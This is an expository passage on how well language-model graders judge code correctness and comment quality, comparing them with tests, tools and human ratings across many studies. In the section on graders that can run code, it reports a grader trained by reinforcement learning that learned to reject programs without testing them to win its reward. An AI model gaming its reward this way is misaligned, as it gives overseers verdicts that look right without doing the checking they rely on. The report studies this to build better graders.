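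Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, calculated several of these measures for the same scores. A judge and an expert each scored 100 answers from 0 to 5:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same score | 55% |
| Within one point | 92% |
| Weighted kappa (linear) | 0.66 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 0.71 |
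| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.80 |

This judge could look mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on whether a paper reported only the first row or only the second. The team had also used these 100 answers to refine the judge's prompt, so its agreement on new answers may be lower.

Graders with similar correlations to human scores can still differ greatly in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. If developers used a fixed score cutoff to choose training data, replacing one grader with another could change most of the training set.

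The average difference from human scores, with its sign, is worth reporting alongside any measure of agreement. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports both for ChatGPT's ratings of developers' prompts on a scale from 0 to 2. Agreement was highest on how much context a prompt gave, with a weighted kappa of 0.53, but ChatGPT's scores were on average 0.45 points lower than the human scores. On whether a prompt gave a way to check the answer, kappa was only 0.32, though the average difference was almost zero. Adding a constant to ChatGPT's scores could partly correct the ratings of context, but it would not improve the ratings of whether the answer could be checked.

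Weighted kappa and the average difference are reasonable measures to use together for comments scored from 1 to 5, though alpha replaces kappa if there are more than two raters. If developers only want to pick the best of several docstrings for the same function, rank correlation is enough, as long as they calculate it separately for each function.

### What the grades are compared with

All of these measures treat the reference judgement as correct, but it is often wrong. For example, the student's median function from earlier fails on lists with an even number of values, but it passes if the only test uses the list 3, 1, 2. A careful grader that rejects the function is then recorded as making a false rejection, while one that misses the bug gets credit. Weak tests therefore make good graders look too strict, and tests with wrong expected answers penalise them for accepting correct code.

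Tests can be inconsistent too. Before measuring their judges, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota ran the same functions repeatedly and dropped six programming tasks whose test results changed between runs.

Automatic tools are a worse reference for comments than for functionality. A linter can check that a docstring exists, and other tools calculate the share of lines that are comments. A tool that counts docstrings as comments would give 25% to the student's faulty median function, since one of its four lines is a docstring, and 20% to the correct version with the vague docstring. Neither figure depends on the docstring's content. A grader that agreed closely with such a tool would only be rewarding longer comments.

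Human raters also disagree, so the usual yardstick is how well they agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.80 between its human raters and counted a language model as human-like if its average was within one standard deviation of theirs. The models that passed had kappas from 0.78 to 0.82. By the same reasoning, a kappa of 0.5 could be a good result for a criterion on which people reach only 0.5, although agreement that low would also show that the criterion needs a better definition.

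Measured agreement between human graders can be unreliable when the sample is small or most items get the same score. In the study by Sserunjogi and colleagues, two researchers scored 80 prompts in four groups, the smallest with 13. Their raw agreement ranged from 23% to 92%, and weighted kappa from −0.57 to 0.56, depending on the group and criterion. When nearly every score is the same, chance agreement is close to 1, so one or two disagreements can reduce kappa to zero. This could affect conciseness scores for comments, since the human averages described earlier were all high.

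### What repeated grading can repair

If a grader's scores vary from run to run, developers can grade each program several times and take the average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one grade has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ independent grades has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k - 1) r}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between programs. The rest comes from chance. At a reliability of 0.5, the two sources contribute equally. Averaging four independent grades cuts the chance variation to a quarter and doesn't change the variation from lasting differences, so reliability becomes 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result, 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. Each additional grade adds less, and averaging ten raises reliability only to 0.91.

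Averaging repeated grades reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. If a grader always relies on the docstring and gives a faulty median function a 9, the average of 100 grades is still 9. Majority votes have the same limit. Suppose a grader is right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are random, with the same 80% chance of being right about any program in any run, the majority of three verdicts is right about 90% of the time. If it instead misjudges the same 20% of programs in every run, voting doesn't improve its accuracy. The GPT judge in *Bias in the Loop* seems closer to the second case, since it probably made most of its mistakes twice.

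In Sunkavalli's essay data, chance variation between runs made up only 7.8% of the variation in scores. Differences between the judges, in general strictness or in their opinions of particular essays, made up about 31%. Nine of the 12 judges had a reliability of at least 0.8 from a single grade, so repeating the grading could not improve it much. Some of the variation also came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it to zero made the judges more consistent but barely changed how strict they were. A temperature of zero also makes repeated grades nearly identical, so they aren't independent and the formula no longer applies.

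Even averaging the scores of different models can't remove mistakes that they all make, such as overlooking the same rare bug.

### Checking a small sample

Finding shared mistakes requires an outside check, such as an audit in which people judge a random sample of the programs the grader has already scored. They use good tests to judge functionality and read the comments carefully, and they should not see the grader's scores. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it. Developers also need to keep the audit sample separate from any examples they use to improve the prompt.

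The number of correct and faulty programs in a sample matters more than its total size. The false acceptance rate depends only on the faulty ones. If the true rate is 23%, a sample with 100 faulty programs will estimate it to within about 8 percentage points (with 95% confidence), and one with 400 to within about 4. To include 100 faulty programs, a random sample needs about 140 programs if 70% of the student's programs are faulty, but about 1,000 if only 10% are. When faulty programs are that rare, developers may want to run tests first and choose more of the programs that fail. Even if the grader makes no mistakes on 100 faulty programs, its true false acceptance rate could still be about 3%.

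The corrected pass rate can take impossible values when there are very few human labels of one kind. One data set in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three such labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected pass rate. When the grader has scored a very large number of programs, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the audit, and the standard error is

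$$\frac{1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}\sqrt{(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of faulty and correct programs in the audit. For the grader in the example, an audit of 100 of each gives a pass rate of 30%, plus or minus about 10 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many programs, or 800 in total.

Checking 200 random programs without using the grader would give a better margin, about 6 points. Lee and colleagues show that when a grader is equally good at recognising correct and faulty answers, the correction beats direct checking only if the grader recognises more than about 85% of each. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met this threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. For many graders, then, an audit is more useful for identifying the kinds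 of mistakes they make than for correcting their pass rates.

A method called PPI++ combines the two. It starts with the pass rate among the human-checked programs, then adjusts it according to whether the grader passed a larger or smaller share of the full batch than of the sample. A poor grader's scores get little weight, so the result depends mostly on the human checks. PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, although on the biology questions it still estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points when the true lead was 4.8.

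A small audit can correct a grader's general strictness in scoring. Sunkavalli compared each judge's scores with human scores on a few essays, then shifted the judge's other scores by the average difference. This cut the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays and to 160 with 100. Individual pass/fail decisions were still unreliable. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the shift and 10% after it, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

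An audit shows how reliable a grader is only on programs like those audited. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 human-checked pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones. But in none of the checked pairs did both comments come from human reviewers, so the team had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs. A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't have tested that assumption. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) likewise notes that more data would have narrowed the uncertainty in its own audit of 288 items without showing that the audited items resembled the rest.

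Measuring reliability in a teacher-student loop means drawing a new sample after each round of training and checking again whenever the grader changes. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores in Sunkavalli's study by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the study's five version changes. Detecting the fifth and smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

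## How well do grades for functionality agree with tests?

Graders have become much better at predicting whether a program will pass its tests. A few years ago the best graders barely beat chance, and by late 2026 the best were right about more than 90% of contest programs. However, the studies behind these figures used different programs, and a grader that does well on one kind of faulty code can do badly on another.

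### GPT-4-turbo and the small open models

Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge whether each of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions was correct or wrong. Developers wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. Each judge saw the task description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the function itself, but no tests or reference solution.

GPT-4-turbo agreed best with the tests, but its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the faulty ones. In Python it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the faulty ones. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, barely distinguished correct Java functions from faulty ones, accepting 82% of the former and 79% of the latter.

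Filtering with such a grader improves the training set only slightly. If 30 of a student's 100 Java functions are correct, GPT-4-turbo would accept about 22 correct functions and 35 faulty ones. About 62% of the training set would then be faulty, down from 70% before grading.

The team also checked whether the correct verdicts came from understanding the code. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and made two new versions of each. One had a bug inserted by a tool. The other behaved like the original but was written slightly differently, for example with a "while" loop instead of a "for" loop or with a renamed variable.

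Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% of those in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half of the harmless rewrites. Some of their success with the bugs therefore came from a tendency to reject any changed code.

Even so, GPT-4-turbo separated buggy versions from harmless ones far better than it had separated ordinary faulty functions from correct ones. Inserted bugs are probably easier to notice because one wrong operator looks out of place in an otherwise sensible function, whereas a model that has misunderstood a task writes code that fits its misunderstanding. A student model's mistakes are mostly misunderstandings, so tests with inserted bugs are likely to overstate how well a grader will do in a teacher-student loop.

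### Small models trained as judges

GPT-4.1-mini did much better in the later study by Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, with a kappa of 0.54 on 5,641 Java functions written by five small models. The improvement comes partly from the newer grader and partly from the tasks. About three quarters of them came from Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short exercises, while the earlier study used only functions from real projects.

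Before fine-tuning, four open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters had kappas between 0.00 and 0.35 on the same functions. Fine-tuning them on 19,484 other functions and their test results raised the kappas to between 0.45 and 0.57. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, slightly outperformed GPT-4.1-mini. Putting two judged examples in the prompt without fine-tuning made little difference.

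Training mostly made the small judges stricter. The share of faulty functions they accepted fell from 48% to 8% for Llama-3.2 3B and from 78% to 15% for Gemma-3 4B, but both also rejected more of the correct ones. The training and test functions came from the same sets of tasks and the same five models, so these judges may do worse on another model's code.

The probability that a trained judge assigned to its answer helped predict whether the answer was right. When the team counted only verdicts in which Llama had at least 90% confidence, more than 80% of the functions it called correct were correct. This left a quarter of the functions without a verdict, which is a minor drawback in a loop where the student can always write more.

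The researchers read 223 faulty functions that the trained Qwen model still accepted and found that 60% contained an error in the algorithm itself, rather than a subtle problem of style or context.

### What reasoning added

Reasoning models write a long analysis before they answer, in which they can trace a program on an example and correct mistakes in their own reasoning. *CodeJudgeBench* shows how much this helps. The table gives the accuracy of six of its 26 judges on pairs of correct and faulty answers, where guessing would give 50%.

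| Judge | Reasoning model | New programs | Repairs | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 53% | 58% | 53% |
| Self-Taught 70B | No | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82% | 85% | 79% |

Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught 70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta trained specifically as a judge. The reasoning models are also newer, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

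Extra training as a judge didn't help the reasoning models. RM-R1-32B, which had this training, averaged 63% over the three kinds of pair, while the general-purpose QwQ-32B averaged 76%. The researchers suspect that the training data for judges contains too little code and too many general preferences. That would fit the success of the small judges above, which learned from test results.

The best judges were still weak on the hardest new programs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% and Claude 4 Opus 52%. These scores are low partly because the benchmark counts a pair as hard when few of the leading judges got it right.

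Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. Other judges were also less accurate on Gemini's pairs. Each pair needs a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, and stronger models tend to fail on harder problems, so their pairs tend to come from harder problems. This suggests that grading may be more reliable when the student is much weaker than the grader.

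Choosing among several attempts is harder than judging one pair. With five attempts at each problem, the judge succeeded only if it preferred the correct program to every faulty one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 42% on its own. When ten open models instead scored each program separately on a scale of 1 to 5, the correct and faulty programs tied in 37% to 60% of the pairs.

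### Names that don't exist

Some faulty code looks normal because its only error is a plausible name for something that doesn't exist. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such errors. Each sample is a real source file with a gap and two ways to fill it. The faulty version differs from the right one in a single invented method, parameter, variable or import (a line that loads code from another package). The judge sees the two versions separately and gets credit only if it accepts the right one and rejects the faulty one.

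In an early round, the best judge, GPT-5.2-Codex, got both right for 56% of the samples with invented imports and 90% of those with undefined variables. The researchers describe these figures as a lower bound because a language model had written the faulty versions and nobody had yet run them, so some of the "invented" names may have been real.

Erfanian and colleagues then ran every sample, kept those in which the correct version worked and the faulty one failed with the expected error, and had three experts review the results. On the remaining 1,951 samples, Claude Opus 4.5 judged both versions correctly 92% of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex 88% and GPT-4o-mini 52%. The comparison between companies may not be quite fair, because the researchers had chosen samples that misled a panel of four judges, three from OpenAI and none from Anthropic.

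Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 98% of the correct versions and rejected 94% of the faulty ones, so leniency was the larger problem. It did worst on imports, at 83%, compared with 98% for undefined variables. A grader can find an undefined variable by reading the file, but judging whether a package exists depends on what it learned in training.

### The newest graders

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as graders of 900 C++ programs, which five language models and five human programmers wrote for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. A third of the programs pass the official tests, so a grader that rejected everything would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 94% of the programs for the easier problems and 91% of those for the harder ones, without running any of them. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 95% and 82%, respectively.

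The same researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on 1,046 faulty programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of these. A grader that rejected everything would also score well here, but GPT-5.5 produced a valid input that broke the program in 77% of cases, so most of its rejections were based on real faults. For these programs, it was a better check than the site's original tests.

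Grading repairs to large software projects is different because the grader sees only a small part of the code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini judged patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 real issues. The judges read the issue description and the patch, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' tests.

The judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them, even when Li compared patches for the same issue. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent system, the rank correlation between an agent's capability and the judges' false acceptance rate was 0.94. The agents also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that capability was the cause. One possible explanation is that a stronger agent's failed patches look more like correct ones.

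A student that improves each round could therefore become harder to grade, even though the grader is still the stronger model. Error rates from earlier versions of the student are a poor way to correct for this. When Li used the error rates for one version of an agent to correct the pass rate of the next, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

### Too lenient or too strict

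Most of the graders so far accepted too much faulty code, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found graders that rejected too much correct code. Jin and Chen collected a correct and a buggy solution for each of more than 700 Python tasks and asked five models whether each solution met the requirement. One prompt asked for only a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how many correct HumanEval solutions each model rejected.

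| Grader | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |

Every model was stricter when asked for a verdict and a fix than when asked for a verdict alone. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 36% to 88%. The models probably took the request for a fix as a sign that the code was wrong. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so this result is consistent with the finding that reasoning helps.

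The stricter prompt did catch a few more bugs: GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval solutions with the short prompt and none with the longest. If 30 of a student's 100 programs were correct, the grader would accept about 22 correct programs and two faulty ones with the short prompt, and eight correct ones and no faulty ones with the longest. Some developers might accept losing about 14 correct programs to avoid two faulty ones, since the student can write more. The loss would matter more if the grader mostly rejected unusual solutions, because the student would then receive only conventional ones.

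GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval solutions, while GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the faulty Java functions. The kind of bug probably explains much of this difference. The buggy HumanEval solutions were correct programs with inserted faults, which GPT-4-turbo was also good at catching. GPT-4o may therefore miss more than 2.4% of students' own mistakes.

Missing context is another cause of leniency. Crupi and colleagues examined 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each of their eight judges. In 37% of the false acceptances the judge missed a bug, in 32% it lacked information about other code that the function needed to use, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. More context would not have solved the whole problem, since the judges did no better on the 138 tasks whose functions needed nothing from outside the standard library.

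A third of the false rejections that Crupi and colleagues examined either criticised code that wasn't in the function or claimed that the function lacked something it already had. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections and found that 48% claimed a general error in the logic, often without giving an input that would trigger it. Another 14% added a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "<" in place of "≤"), and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style and speed were rare.

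A grader might likewise reject the corrected median function from earlier because it causes an error if the list is empty, even though the task description doesn't mention empty lists. Some such rejections are defensible, because a short description can have more than one reasonable reading and the reference solution follows only one.

The explanations are not always a reliable way to spot these mistakes. Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation. In 93% of them, it rejected the program and then explained why the program was right. Models that correctly rejected a buggy program were much better at describing what would go wrong than at naming the cause. GPT-4o described the symptom correctly for 98% of the HumanEval bugs it caught, but identified the type of bug for only 59%.

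### Does solving a task predict grading it?

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota measured how well language models write code and how well they grade it on the same 145 tasks, so we can check directly whether the best programmer is also the best grader.

| Model | Tasks solved in one attempt | Kappa as a judge | Kappa after training as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 0.54 | Not trained |
| Gemma-3 4B | 42% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
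| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 36% | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Before any training, GPT-4.1-mini was the best at both writing programs and judging whether they were correct. Gemma solved more tasks than Qwen but was a much worse judge. After training, Qwen judged about as well as GPT-4.1-mini, although before training it could solve only a little over half as many tasks. Recognising a correct program evidently takes some skills that writing one doesn't, and a small model can learn them from examples.

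*CodeJudgeBench* reports a similar result. DeepCoder-14B, a model trained for programming, performs about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini on contest problems, but as a judge it averaged 66%, the same as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model just over half its size.

A model's ability to write code and its ability to judge code are more closely linked when both depend on the same knowledge. In *DELULU*, imports were the hardest gaps both to fill and to judge. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B filled 77% of the import gaps successfully, compared with 85% to 91% for the other categories. A model that doesn't know which packages exist will struggle with both tasks. Developers can therefore predict how well a model will grade better from its results on the same kind of task than from a general coding score, which is of little use for this.

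### Graders that can run the code

A grader that only reads the student's median function has to work out what it does with an even number of values. If the grader can run code, it can call the function with 1, 2, 3 and 4 and see that it returns 3. It still has to choose an input with an even number of values and determine that the correct answer is 2.5.

Deng and colleagues let some of their graders run Python and system commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. These graders could write their own tests but could not see the official tests or a reference solution. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on the Olympiad programs.

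| Grader | Easier problems, reading only | Easier problems, running code | Harder problems, reading only | Harder problems, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75% | 96% | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 66% | 86% | 65% | 65% |
| Arbiter (Qwen3.6-35B after training) | – | 94% | – | 85% |

Running code helped both untrained models a lot on the easier problems. On the harder ones, it helped DeepSeek less and Qwen not at all, presumably because Qwen couldn't think of the inputs that mattered or work out the correct outputs. GPT-5.5 only read the programs, but it still beat all three on the harder problems.

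The researchers trained Arbiter with reinforcement learning to make better use of the sandbox. In their first attempt, they rewarded only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model learned to reject programs without testing them, and its use of the sandbox fell from about five calls per program to less than one. For Arbiter, they changed the reward so that most of the credit for a rejection depended on finding a valid input that broke the program.

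Being able to run code also made graders more likely to accept faulty programs. Of the 1,046 faulty programs that had passed a site's standard tests, Qwen rejected 88% when it could only read them and 67% when it could run them. DeepSeek's rejection rate fell from 73% to 63%. Yet both found inputs that broke the programs much more often when they could run code, with Qwen's rate rising from 11% to 31% and DeepSeek's from 22% to 49%. When they could only read, they rejected many faulty programs without being able to show what was wrong. Once they could run code, they seem to have accepted programs that passed their own tests.

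An input that breaks a program is strong evidence against it, and can reveal a fault that the official tests missed. Failing to find such an input is much weaker evidence that the program is correct. On the harder Olympiad problems, about 22% of the programs that Arbiter accepted were faulty. In a comparison run, a penalty for false acceptances reduced this to 19%, but the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted also fell, from 77% to 63%.

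This level of agreement may be good enough for picking the best of many attempts. Deng and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model write 64 solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. A solution picked at random was correct 66% of the time, and one picked with a single Arbiter call per solution was correct 83% of the time. Perfect selection would have reached only 86%, because some problems had no correct solution among the 64.

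Running the code can also correct a grader that is too strict. When a grader rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, they overturned the rejection. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, this cut false rejections from 71% to 23% but raised false acceptances from zero to 1.8%. But the method used the benchmark's own tests and some new ones written by GPT-4o. Anyone who already has good tests has less need for a grader, and the method would probably work less well without them.

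Running code can cost less than having a language model read it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, a system that looks for security flaws by running programs. On test inputs with known answers, FALCON's fixed checks were right 97.5% of the time, and adding a language model as the last stage raised this to 98.7%. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the full system cost about 9 cents per example, while having GPT-5.2 judge the source code alone cost $1.23. The accuracy figures depend on having the right inputs, which FALCON has to find for itself in normal use.

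*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (November 2026) also found tests more reliable than reading. It compared a test-based checker with three kinds of judge built on Claude Haiku, using answers from simulation programs that language models had written. The checker and judges were all adjusted to accept the same number of answers. Between 1.1% and 3.5% of the answers the judges accepted were wrong, compared with at most 0.2% for the checker. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

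Some code is hard to run safely in a sandbox. For example, GitHub Actions workflows automatically build, test or release software, and their steps may need access to a project's servers and passwords. *FLOWSTEP* (2026) compared five language models' judgments of such steps with human ratings instead of tests. The best model's agreement with people was 0.70 (Krippendorff's alpha), about 0.12 lower than people's agreement with each other.

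## How well do grades for comments agree with people and tools?

No test can show that a comment is good, so researchers compare grades for comments with human ratings, with the output of analysis tools, or with the choices developers make while they work. The best graders agree fairly well with people about whether a comment covers what the code does, but less well about whether it is concise and easy to read. They are poor at predicting which of two pieces of code a developer will choose.

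### What a tool can measure

A comment can be true, complete, brief, clear or useful without being all of these. For example, the docstring of the student's median function is brief and clear, but false for lists with an even number of values. Analysis tools can measure things related to these qualities, but not the qualities themselves.

| Quality | What a reader has to judge | The nearest thing a tool can measure |
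|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the code does what the comment claims | Words that the comment and the code share |
| Completeness | Whether anything important is missing | Whether a comment exists, and the share of lines that are comments |
| Brevity | Whether any of it is unnecessary | Number of words |
| Clarity | Whether the intended reader will understand it | Length of words and sentences |
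| Usefulness | Whether it saves the reader time | Nothing directly |

A bad comment can score well on every measurement in the last column. For example, the docstring "Get the result from the values" exists, is short, uses simple words and shares the word "values" with the code, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 88% of practitioners expected generated comments to be accurate, 88% concise, and 82% fluent and grammatical.

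Researchers who build comment generators often use a different kind of tool, a similarity metric such as BLEU. It counts the words and phrases that a generated comment shares with a reference, usually the original developer's comment. Most studies of prompts for summarising code still rely on such metrics, according to a review by Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*.

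The number of words a comment shares with a reference comment is a poor measure of whether it is true. If the reference is "Return the median of a list of numbers", the comment "Return the mean of a list of numbers" shares seven of its eight words but is false. "Find the middle value, averaging the two middle ones if needed" is true of the corrected function and shares only the word "the".

The reference may also be worse than the comment under test. In Crupi and colleagues' study, the Java developers' own comments averaged 2.97 out of 5 for content adequacy, while GPT-4-turbo's summaries averaged 4.68. A metric that rewards similarity to the developers' comments could therefore penalise better ones. Some newer metrics use a language model to compare meanings instead of words, but when Katzy and colleagues tested two of them, the scores for genuine comments overlapped considerably with the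 scores for random noise.

### Ratings of code summaries

Crupi and colleagues compared model graders with people directly, using 99 long Java functions and 99 long Python functions. Each function had the original developer's comment and summaries by five models: CodeLlama in three sizes, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Three people rated every summary on three criteria, and the same five models then graded all the summaries. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, with the models compared against the median of the three human ratings.

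| Criterion | People with one another (Java / Python) | GPT-4-turbo with people | GPT-3.5-turbo with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.36 | −0.23 / −0.37 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.25 |

GPT-4-turbo agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other only on the content of Python summaries. The comparison favours the models a little, because a median of three ratings is steadier than one person's rating. The three CodeLlama models showed no agreement with people on any criterion, and most of their agreement scores were below zero.

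Even so, GPT-4-turbo's scores for summaries matched people's scores much better than its judgments of code matched test results. Crupi and colleagues suggest this is because language models learn from so much ordinary text. Judging a summary is also easier in one way, because a grader can often notice an omission without working out exactly what the code does.

The values for conciseness are low partly because people gave nearly all the summaries high scores, so the scores varied little. GPT-4-turbo's average conciseness score for each source of Java summaries was within 0.4 points of the human average. CodeLlama 7B was plainly wrong, giving a 3 to 354 of the 594 Java summaries when the median human rating was 5.

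Fluency is also hard to grade because it depends on the reader. The human raters were told to give a summary a 5 if anyone could understand it, a 4 if it might require some knowledge of the subject, and a 3 if it was easy only for developers who knew that system. A language model has been trained on text about most subjects and many systems, so its scores may not reflect what a newcomer would find difficult. That would fit GPT-4-turbo's scores for the Java developers' own comments, which averaged 0.76 points higher than the human ratings.

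Changing the prompt raised agreement on some criteria but lowered it on others. Asking GPT-4-turbo to reason first raised its alpha for the content of Java summaries from 0.58 to 0.60, but lowered it for conciseness from 0.40 to 0.17. A prompt that works well for one criterion therefore needs a separate check for the others.

When Crupi and colleagues averaged GPT-4-turbo's content scores for summaries by the five models and the developers, the order matched the human ranking except that the last two were swapped. But GPT-4-turbo overrated the worst source most, scoring CodeLlama 7B's summaries 0.63 points too high and its own only 0.13 points too high. In a teacher-student loop, the student is usually the weakest writer, so a cutoff based on GPT-4-turbo's scores would probably admit some summaries that people would reject.

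### Removing the comments

If comments matter to a grader, deleting them should lower the score. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) tested this with 12 Java classes (files that group related functions and data) from OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. Nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 scored the readability of each class from 0 to 100, ten times each. They then made three altered versions of the classes. One had no comments, one had its variable and method names replaced with the names of vegetables and spices, and one had fixes for the problems that a static analysis tool reported.

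The study compared the models' scores with the output of two other tools. One was SonarQube, a static analysis tool that many companies use. The other was a readability classifier by Scalabrino and colleagues, a small statistical model that calculates a score from measurable features of the code. Researchers have tested the classifier on 600 pieces of code that more than 5,000 people had rated.

| Change to the code | SonarQube | Readability classifier (12 scores) | Language models (108 average scores) |
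|---|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | Comment percentage close to zero, a few more warnings | 11 fell, 1 rose | About 40 fell, 9 rose |
| Names replaced | No change | 10 changed by less than 3%, 2 fell by 10% or more | 96 fell, none rose |
| Reported problems fixed | Far fewer warnings | 4 rose, 4 fell | 16 rose, 14 fell |

The classifier's scores fell more consistently when the comments were removed because it calculates some of its features from them, including how readable they are and how many words they share with the code. Without comments to measure, these features lower the score whether or not a person would find the class harder to read.

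Without comments, the language models could still work out what the code did from its names and logic. Removing the comments from one class, which represents the months of the year, shortened it from 526 lines to 177. The classifier's score for it fell by 15%, but seven of the nine language models gave it the same average score as before.

Replacing the names with words such as "potato" and "parsley" had the opposite effect. The classifier checks whether names are dictionary words and whether different parts of the code use the same vocabulary. The replacements are dictionary words, and using them throughout a class makes its vocabulary look consistent. The language models detected that the names had nothing to do with the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell by at least 20% for every class and by 78% for one.

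The models' explanations followed the same pattern. Simões and Venson found 890 complaints about poor names in the 1,080 explanations for the versions with vegetable names, but only 64 complaints about missing documentation in the 1,080 explanations for the versions without comments. Explanations were limited to 450 characters, so the models may have detected the missing comments without mentioning them.

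The experiment doesn't show whether the models or the classifier were right, because nobody rated these versions of the code. The models had probably seen the original classes in training, so they would need the comments less. Much of the documentation in a public library is for people who use a class without reading its code, so removing it may not make the code itself harder to read.

In a teacher-student loop, a general readability score rewards the student little for writing comments, so developers who want comments need to grade them separately. SonarQube's comment percentage and number of warnings can't replace that separate grade. In one case, removing a comment also removed a warning, because the comment contained the word "FIXME", which programmers use to mark unfinished work.

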